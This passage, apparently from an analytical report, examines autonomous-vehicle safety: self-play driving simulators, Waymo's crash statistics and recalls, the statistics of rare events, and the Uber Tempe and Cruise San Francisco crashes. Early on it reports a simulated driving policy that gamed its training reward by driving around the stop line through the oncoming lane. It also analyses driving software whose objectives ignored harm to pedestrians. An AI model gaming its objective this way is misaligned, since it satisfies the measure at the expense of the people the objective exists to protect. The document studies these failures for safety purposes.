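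The researchers also report an average of more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. The first figure comes from Gigaflow itself, with less noise than in training and every car running the same policy at its safest settings. It shows that copies of the policy drive well together, but not how often the policy would crash among people, who have not learned its conventions.

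Sisask and colleagues tried to build a system similar to Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu and got much worse results. On one set of CARLA routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. In Waymax, the better one collided in 2.2 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.43 per cent for Gigaflow. Their networks were a tenth of the size and trained on 57 and 630 years of driving, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether Gigaflow's results could be reproduced with equal resources.

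Their failures are still informative because they had different causes. The researchers attributed about 84 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they watched to a difference in rules. Their simulator penalized a car for touching the stop line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also penalized cars that had crossed the line but had not fully entered the junction when the light changed. In the other 16 per cent, the policy drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, where its training reward had no penalty. This specification gaming would be a fault on the training streets too.

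### Generated worlds and real roads

If training lacks variety, developers can generate more varied scenes, but these help only if they resemble real traffic in the ways that affect driving. *TerraZero* (2026) trains self-play policies in worlds generated by a program, and Waymo generates rare scenes for its own simulator. PlusAI, a self-driving truck developer, says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it uses self-play to prepare its trucks for rare, dangerous encounters.

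*DriveZero* added 237,000 simulated scenes to about 100,000 real ones and tested the planner on NAVSIM's harder version. In the first stage, which uses the original recorded scenes, the score fell from 84.1 to 82.3. In the second, which places the car in shifted positions and renders what it would see, the score rose from 60.8 to 69.1. The extra scenes helped most where recordings are scarce. Some of the second-stage gain could also come from the planner getting used to computer-made images, which that stage uses too.

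Xiaomi has also taken its self-play teacher onto public roads. The version for real cars trained in worlds based on the company's driving logs, with varied conditions and some of the errors that the cars' perception software makes. It then drove a small fleet in real traffic, including on a crowded city road. This is better evidence than any benchmark that such a policy can drive outside the simulator. But Xiaomi published only a demonstration, without distances, interventions or crash rates, so readers can't tell how safely the policy drives. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes running a policy trained in CARLA on a full-size vehicle without any training on real roads, and notes that such trials are still rare.

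Measuring the gap between simulation and reality directly would require running the same drive in a simulator and on the road. *DriveE2E* (2025), a simulator benchmark based on real intersections, does not do this because traffic at an intersection never repeats itself exactly, and controlling it artificially could endanger other road users. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) avoided this problem by using a small vehicle indoors, with tests ranging from pure simulation to fully physical driving. Some failures did not carry over from one kind of test to another. Such tests can show that the gap exists, but not how large it is for a full-size car in traffic.

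*Sim2Val* (2025) comes closer to ordinary driving. It took events from road tests of a real car, replayed the first two seconds of each and let the simulator continue for eight more. Measures of lane keeping and distance to other road users were highly correlated between the real and simulated drives. This is encouraging for curves, intersections and stops, where the simulator starts from a real situation and has only eight seconds to diverge from it. It is much weaker evidence about rare events that the road tests never included.

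## Why do rare situations still defeat robotaxis with a strong safety record?

Most of a robotaxi's driving consists of curves, intersections and stops, where simulated and real drives agreed best, and Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. But between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, and California banned them from its freeways. Their crash rate can stay low despite these failures because it is an average over millions of miles, so a mistake that happens once in several million miles and usually hurts nobody barely changes it.

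### What the crash record measures

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) had previously reported more than 220 million through March and said the fleet was adding over 4 million a week. The table compares the latest crash counts with what Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The counts are approximations calculated from the company's published percentages and differences.

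| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator, which include very minor bumps. For comparison with human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same cities, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police.

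That last adjustment favours Waymo, but Waymo's injury crash rate is still much lower than the human rate without it. The adjustment raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67, which increases Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes from 74 to 82 per cent.

The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes. Even if the long-run average were almost nine, three could occur by chance, and that average would still be 85 per cent below the human benchmark. Waymo also leaves a case out of this category until it obtains the police report, so the count may rise.

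Waymo reports 65 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in Los Angeles and 90 per cent fewer in San Francisco. Most of that difference comes from the benchmark itself, which is 2.49 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates are much closer, at 0.86 and 0.67. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said in Waymo's June release that the consistency across locations supports the company's conclusions.

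Waymo's safety advantage varies a lot by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, though the totals don't show how often the robotaxi was the car in front.

Two limits of the safety record matter most for the failures of 2025 and 2026. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so it gives little guidance on how the cars handle them. The comparison also includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle, so a car that passes a school bus while children are crossing but hits nobody adds miles to the record without adding a crash.

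### Stopped for the bus, then gone

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, is extended. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating a Waymo car that had stopped for such a bus in Atlanta and then driven around the front of it. The car passed close to students getting off and continued along the other side of the bus, past the stop arm.

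Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In August 2025, the company released a version that predicted other road users' intentions differently. This version sometimes classified a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the robotaxi on to clear the path.

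The priority features were older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. Engineers who tested the new predictions separately might have found them better than the old ones. The fault came from combining the new predictions with the priority features, and it took effect on public roads in mid-September, when Waymo deployed the release widely. The first known case was on 22 September.

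Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that their cars were passing school buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November they updated every affected vehicle so that clearing the way for other vehicles no longer took precedence over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November, but no collisions. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn. That works out to roughly one such citation per 1.2 million miles, compared with about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles.

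The violations continued after the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 by the time Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had a fix and planned a recall. By late January 2026 the count had reached 23, and a district spokesperson said violations had continued after the recall, according to Education Week (2026).

The best-documented later case happened in Austin on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The weather was clear and the road dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a question to a remote human assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car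 drove past the extended stop arms.

This failure was different from the one Waymo had repaired. The software could not confidently identify what its sensors had detected, and the person whose job was to identify it gave the wrong answer. The car was not acting to clear the way for the bus, so changing the software's priorities in November could not have prevented the failure.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the software fix. The agency kept the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*). Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March. If that is right, later changes may have solved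 the problem, but citations depend on a camera or a police officer recording the violation, and schools close for the summer.

The public counts can't show whether Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses more often than human drivers do. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. Even a low rate would do little to reassure a school district if the cars keep making a mistake that Waymo said it had fixed.

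### Water the car had detected

In the opening section's invented example, the software mistook deep water in an underpass for wet asphalt. In a real case on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away.

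To save this car, the software needed a good estimate of the water's depth, or a rule to stop when it had none. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, and stopping on a fast road is dangerous when the water is only a few centimetres deep. Waymo doesn't explain in the filing whether the estimate or the rule was missing.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, but at first it changed only where and when they could drive, using weather controls and altered maps to keep them off faster roads when flood risk was elevated. The cars still responded to water as before, so the protection depended on predicting where floods would occur. In May, heavy rain stranded another Waymo car in Atlanta. Waymo resumed service in San Antonio only in September, after updating its software to detect floodwater better and navigate around it.

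The next test was a storm in San Francisco on 18 November. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* also reports that the company suspended its service that day. Getting stuck is much better than being swept away, and it could mean that the cars had become more cautious about water, but stuck cars also block streets that a city needs clear during a storm.

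### An empty lane behind the cones

Freeway construction zones caused more trouble, partly because several cars tended to make the same mistake on the same day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one car on 11 April and five on 19 April that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered an active construction area.

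Waymo wrote in the filing that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. The fault could therefore lie in the planner, the perception software or both, and in practice the two can be hard to separate. A closed lane is usually empty, so a planner designed to keep away from other vehicles tends to favour it.

Suppose a planner assigns 5 penalty points to staying behind a vehicle that is braking hard and 100 points to entering a construction zone. If it estimates a 3 per cent chance that the next lane is a construction zone, the expected penalty for changing lanes is 3 points, so it changes lanes. At 6 per cent, it stays in its lane. If the next lane really is a construction zone, engineers could prevent the mistake by improving recognition so that the estimate rises above 5 per cent, or by doubling the penalty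 for construction zones. Because either change would be enough, engineers couldn't tell from a single incident whether the estimate or the penalty was wrong.

Waymo changed both in an update that also made the car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. The company gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June it had updated all the driverless vehicles among the 3,871 recalled.

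The incidents resumed in the autumn. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo's next recall documents list eight cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That week, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another tried to get past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back.

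California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working and noted that these followed the restrictions and corrections of May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. On 18 November, Waymo stopped driving on freeways across the country. The next day it filed two recalls that, according to Rivers, cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

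One of Waymo's two recalls concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent remedy when it announced the recalls, though it knew of no collisions or injuries from this problem, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

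A human driver who loses sight of an officer for a moment still knows that somebody is directing traffic. Waymo hasn't published what its software did in those seconds. The software may have gone back to the usual rules once the officer was out of view, much as the simulated planner stayed in the wrong lane once the cones had left its camera image.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, argues that these situations are hard because driving is social as well as rule-based. Hogan had never heard of a rolling roadblock before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police when first encountering one. Hogan had a general idea of what police officers want when they swerve across a road with their lights on, so no rule about roadblocks was necessary.

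### Gaming, or conditions the cars were not ready for?

The three questions from the opening section are whether the system scored well on its objective, whether that objective counted the harm, and whether the system had been prepared for the conditions. Waymo publishes too little about its objectives to answer these with certainty, but the filings provide enough information for reasonable answers.

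The school-bus recall comes closest to specification gaming, but it probably wasn't gaming. Engineers wanted the cars not to hold up buses, and the cars drove off for that reason when they should have waited. Leaving gained nothing even by the literal wording of that goal, because a school bus that has stopped for children isn't going anywhere, so the robotaxi wasn't holding it up. The software made a wrong prediction and then put a minor courtesy ahead of a legal duty that its designers had also built in.

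The conditions were also ordinary. School buses stop on American streets every school day, and the cars had handled them better before August. But the information reaching the planner had changed, and its priorities, which had worked with the old predictions, failed with the new ones. This was a kind of distribution shift inside the software, since conditions on the street had not changed.

The rolling roadblock and the hidden officer are better examples of unfamiliar conditions. They are uncommon, they look different each time, and the right response depends on understanding what somebody wants. Unfamiliarity only partly explains the failures with floods and closed lanes. Deep water on a fast road is rare, and construction layouts vary much more than the cones in a simulator. But the flooded car had detected the water, and Waymo suspected that its planner's priorities were at fault in the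 construction zones. More examples of floods and cones would therefore help only if the company also corrected how its cars weigh them against other dangers.

On this reading, unfamiliar conditions played a part in every case except the school buses, and there is no good evidence of specification gaming in any of them. These cases were also not mainly side effects, because hitting a construction worker or a child is what a driving objective penalizes most. Robotaxis that block streets are a separate problem that belongs with the harms to other road users, as does Cruise's 2023 crash.

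### Why some fixes did not hold

Waymo's fix for its cars' behaviour around school buses removed one of at least two causes. Engineers can trace a failure to a specific flaw in the software, correct it and test the correction thoroughly, and the car may still do the same thing for another reason. Investigators have described only one later cause, the remote assistant's wrong answer. NHTSA's query is meant to find any others.

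Confirming that a fix works also takes a lot of driving. The fleet had eight closed-lane incidents in the 37 days between 1 October and 6 November. At 4 million miles a week, it would have driven about 21 million miles in that time, which works out to one incident per 2.6 million miles. If a new version of the software were no better than the old one, it would still have a 5 per cent chance of driving 7.9 million miles without an incident, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. The whole fleet would need two weeks to cover that distance, and a small group of test cars with safety drivers would need years.

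This calculation assumes that incidents happen independently, but they don't. Every car runs much the same software, so if one mishandles a road closure, the next probably will too, as happened with seven cars on 18 May and three on 9 November. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they don't all make the same mistake at the same closure. Two weeks without a robotaxi incident may only mean that no road crew placed its cones in a way the software mishandles.

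A company can shorten the wait by restaging known incidents in simulation or on a test track to check whether the software now handles them. Waymo validated its school-bus update before releasing it. But restaging known incidents can't show how the software will handle a closure that looks unlike any earlier one.

### How long is the tail?

Each of these situations is rare, but there are many of them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual event, and each happens on average once per 100 million miles. A car would then encounter one of them about every 10,000 miles. A person who drives that far in a year would face about one a year, nearly always of a kind new to them, and would usually cope.

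If events happen at random, the chance that a fleet has not met a given kind after M miles is

e^(−M / 100 million).

After 100 million miles, the probability that the fleet has not seen a given kind of rare situation is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, so roughly 3,700 of the 10,000 kinds remain unseen. At that point, the fleet encounters a new kind about every 27,000 miles (100 million / 3,700).

After 271 million miles, only 7 per cent of the kinds of rare situation would remain unseen, but the fleet would still meet a new kind every 151,000 miles. At 4 million miles a week, that is 26 new kinds a week. About a quarter of the kinds would have turned up once or not at all, and a single encounter may be too little to learn from.

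On these assumptions the problem would soon go away, because the fleet would have met practically everything after a billion miles. But nobody knows how long the real tail is. The table compares the first example with a longer tail of 100,000 kinds of event, each occurring once per billion miles. In both cases, a car meets an unusual event once every 10,000 miles.

| Miles driven | 10,000 kinds: unseen | Miles per new kind | 100,000 kinds: unseen | Miles per new kind |
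|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 3,700 | 27,000 | 90,500 | 11,000 |
| 271 million | 660 | 151,000 | 76,200 | 13,000 |
| 1 billion | fewer than 1 | 220 million | 36,800 | 27,000 |

With the longer tail, a fleet that has driven 271 million miles is hardly better off than a new one. It still meets something new every 13,000 miles, or about 300 times a week. Real events vary in frequency, so progress is probably quick on fairly common oddities and very slow on the rest.

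The number of kinds of rare situation also depends partly on how well the software generalises. If a car can apply what it learned from one flood to any other, that one encounter prepares it for thousands of later ones. But a car that has learned to recognise only one arrangement of cones will face a new kind of situation with each new arrangement. Unlike extra miles, better generalisation therefore reduces the number of kinds the car has to learn separately.

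A growing fleet also encounters rare events more often. Waymo compares 220 million miles to over 250 human lifetimes of driving, or nearly 900,000 miles per lifetime. Something that happens to a human driver once in ten lifetimes would happen to Waymo's fleet about every two weeks. News reports of strange failures could therefore become more frequent even as the cars get safer per mile.

### How many miles would prove it?

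Injury crashes are common enough that a few hundred million miles are enough to compare robotaxis with human drivers, but deaths are too rare for that. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

Americans at the time had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has that same rate r, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). For 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is safer, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

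e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. Waymo's current fleet drives that far in about 16 months. But a single death during the test, even one caused by another driver, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. By the same formula, a fleet could show that it has a lower rate of injury crashes than Waymo's human benchmark by driving 800,000 miles without an injury crash.

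Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. The random error in a count of N deaths is about √N, so an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, needs (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. Waymo would need more than 40 years at its current pace, and a fleet safer than human drivers would need longer because it would have fewer deaths per mile.

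Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in the calculation, but they don't complete the test. The company's published category combines deaths with serious injuries. Kalra and Paddock's figure also includes freeways and every kind of driver and vehicle, which makes it a poor match for robotaxis on city streets. The formula applies only if the same system drives every mile, but Waymo keeps replacing its software. The August 2025 release, which came after more than 100 million driverless miles, introduced a new fault. Miles driven by older software are still evidence about how well Waymo builds and tests its cars, but they are weaker evidence about the current version.

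### The curse of rarity and how testers get round it

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that rarity hampers training as well as testing. Nearly all recorded driving is uneventful, so if one moment in ten million contains a near-crash, a learning algorithm has only a handful of cases from which to learn about crashes, and almost all of its computation goes to data with no information about them. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because when failures become a hundred times rarer, engineers need a hundred times more driving to find the same number.

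The scarcity of dangerous events is a separate difficulty from the long tail, because it would remain even if there were only one kind of dangerous event. A fleet could have met every kind of situation once and still have too few examples of each to learn from or to estimate the risk.

Accelerated testing partly avoids this problem by making dangerous events more common in simulation, then correcting the estimated crash rate for their increased frequency. Suppose that one in 100,000 encounters with another car is a dangerous cut-in, where the other car suddenly moves in front, and that the system under test crashes in one out of 100 cut-ins. That is one crash per 10 million encounters, so without acceleration, testers would have to simulate a billion encounters to observe 100 crashes.

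They can instead make one encounter in ten a dangerous cut-in. The system then crashes once per 1,000 encounters, so 100,000 encounters produce 100 crashes. Because cut-ins are 10,000 times as common as in real traffic, each crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 100,000, or one in 10 million encounters. This is the same answer as before, but it takes a ten-thousandth of the driving.

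Choosing which events to make common is difficult because a dangerous situation usually develops over many small movements by several vehicles. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding traffic to create such situations. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data so the algorithm learned only from the critical ones. They report tests between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving, including trials in which a real car on a test track reacted to simulated traffic.

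The correction depends on accurate frequencies. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the testers believe, the true crash rate is twice their estimate. Nobody has reliable frequencies for a hidden traffic officer or confusingly placed cones. The method also accounts only for events that the simulator can produce. If the simulator never generates a police car weaving across the lanes, the estimated risk from rolling roadblocks is zero, however many encounters the testers run.

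## How have narrow targets harmed people and streets outside the car?

An objective omits any harm its designers did not count, just as a risk estimate omits any danger the simulator can't produce. People outside the car often bear the uncounted harm. Investigators have published enough about two crashes, in Tempe in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, to reconstruct them almost second by second. In both, the software followed a rule that was reasonable for the problem its designers had in mind but left out something that mattered to the pedestrian.

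### Tempe: a pedestrian the software kept relabelling

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An experimental system installed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving the car, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software registered in the last seconds.

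The system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and assigned most classes a typical goal. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The software used this goal and the object's earlier positions to predict a path, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from such a person's movement that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

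| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
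| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 6 metres in the 4.4 seconds between the first and last rows, enough to show that they are crossing. But each time the software relabelled the woman, it discarded her earlier movement, and it treated an object with no history as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the road, as a driver or cyclist would. The car slowed slightly near the end only because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next intersection.

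### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began.

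A second rule applied when the pause ended. The car would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. This was a real concern. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, though the investigators do not say how often sudden braking contributed.

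The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the pause mattered. When the pause began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s², more than the system allowed. If it had started braking immediately within the system's limits, the braking force would have built up slowly, and the car would still have been doing 30 to 35 mph when it reached her. Uber later raised the limit on how quickly braking could change, to 20 m/s³. With that setting, the car would have reached her at a little over 20 mph.

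These estimates leave out the delay in the brakes and the chance that a slower car would have arrived after she had stepped clear. Volvo tested this possibility by simulating its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off. In 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the system slowed the car enough for her to get past. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but in a British closed-track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot. Uber had disabled the system because its radars could interfere with Uber's own and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems.

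The pause was designed to reduce false alarms, and the rule that followed it depended only on whether a crash could be prevented. Neither factored in how badly a crash would hurt someone, so under the rule, hitting a person at 20 mph counted as no better than hitting them at 39 mph.

Still, the software lost more time before the pause than during it. Uber reran the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. This version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is good evidence that the first few seconds mattered most, but weak evidence about other pedestrians, because Uber ran the test itself and knew exactly which failure it had to fix.

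Uber also removed the pause and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

### The operator and the company

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that the operator did not watch the road because her phone distracted her. She was streaming a television show and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and did not look up until about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding.

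The investigators also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash. People are poor at supervising a machine that seldom fails, and Uber had made the job harder five months before the crash by cutting the crew from two operators to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the in-car cameras. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

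Pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks were not unusual. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber covered these crossings in its operator training, but its software made almost no allowance for them.

This affects how the crash fits the three questions from the opening section. It was not specification gaming by the software, because the car scored badly on any objective that penalizes collisions. For most of the last 5.6 seconds, the problem was that the car was unprepared for an event that was ordinary rather than rare. In the final 1.2 seconds, the harm was closer to a side effect, because the braking rule gave no credit for making a crash less severe.

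### What the press reported about smooth rides

Citing employees and internal documents, the journalists Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that Uber turned off the car's emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for about April 2018. Official investigators gave false alarms as the reason for the pause and did not report any pressure to prepare for a demonstration.

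Uber did measure comfort. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* describes a performance report for the week of 5 March, about two weeks before the crash. On one road in Scottsdale, the cars averaged 2 miles between "bad experiences", which included hard braking and forceful jerks.

Such a figure would be easy to game. Suppose a car brakes hard ten times in 20 miles, nine times for nothing and once for a pedestrian. It averages 2 miles per bad experience. If engineers stop it from braking hard at all, all ten disappear from the report, including the one that protected the pedestrian.

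4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on the leaks, similarly points out that a team can make the ride smoother by having the car brake for fewer things. It also partly defends Uber. A car that often brakes hard for no reason endangers the drivers behind it, and a prototype with alert safety drivers can do without emergency braking. The commentary questions whether "disabled" is the right word, since Uber may never have had emergency braking that worked well enough to use.

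Uber's executives disputed the wider press account. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reports that Khosrowshahi told a staff meeting that the outlet's article was not a true reflection of the self-driving unit, but admitted that the company had made mistakes. The accounts of the crew reduction are easier to reconcile. Uber told investigators that having one operator per car let it put more test vehicles on the road, and Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles a pair of drivers could log.

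If the employees were right, people at Uber made a demonstration look better by reducing the safety that a good demonstration was supposed to indicate. That would be specification gaming by an organization, much like stopping a simulated car early to protect its score. But the claim rests on unnamed employees and documents that the public has not seen. There is much stronger evidence for the pause and the comfort statistic than for the claim that one led to the other.

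### San Francisco: a collision between two other road users

The second crash involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise (2024) published two reports on the crash in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise and General Motors commissioned the work, and Cruise redacted much of the technical analysis. Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and criticized some of their conclusions.

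At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. Times in the table are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit a pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
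| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again with her underneath |
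| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The Nissan's driver fled, and the police considered that driver most at fault. The Cruise car would not have hit the woman if the Nissan had not thrown her into its path. But the Cruise software had been tracking both the Nissan and the woman, and about 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a crash between the two. The planner checked whether either path would cross the Cruise car's path, but not whether they would cross each other.

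If a planner's goal is to keep its own path clear, a crash in the next lane appears irrelevant until somebody lands in front of the car. A human driver who saw the crash coming might have slowed down, out of concern for the woman or because crashes are unpredictable. The Cruise car had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking across its lane, because its software predicted that she would leave the lane in time. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that accelerating towards someone in a crosswalk may have broken a California rule that requires drivers to take care and slow down.

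Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but its own figures suggest that it could have. Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped in time if the software had ordered braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, which would have left the software about 2.1 seconds to respond. Exponent may have had other reasons for its conclusion, but outsiders can't check them because of the redactions.

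Exponent estimates that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so most human drivers would probably have hit her too. But 2.1 seconds is a long time for a computer, and companies often promote robotaxis for their all-round sensors and fast reactions.

### The rule for a safe stop

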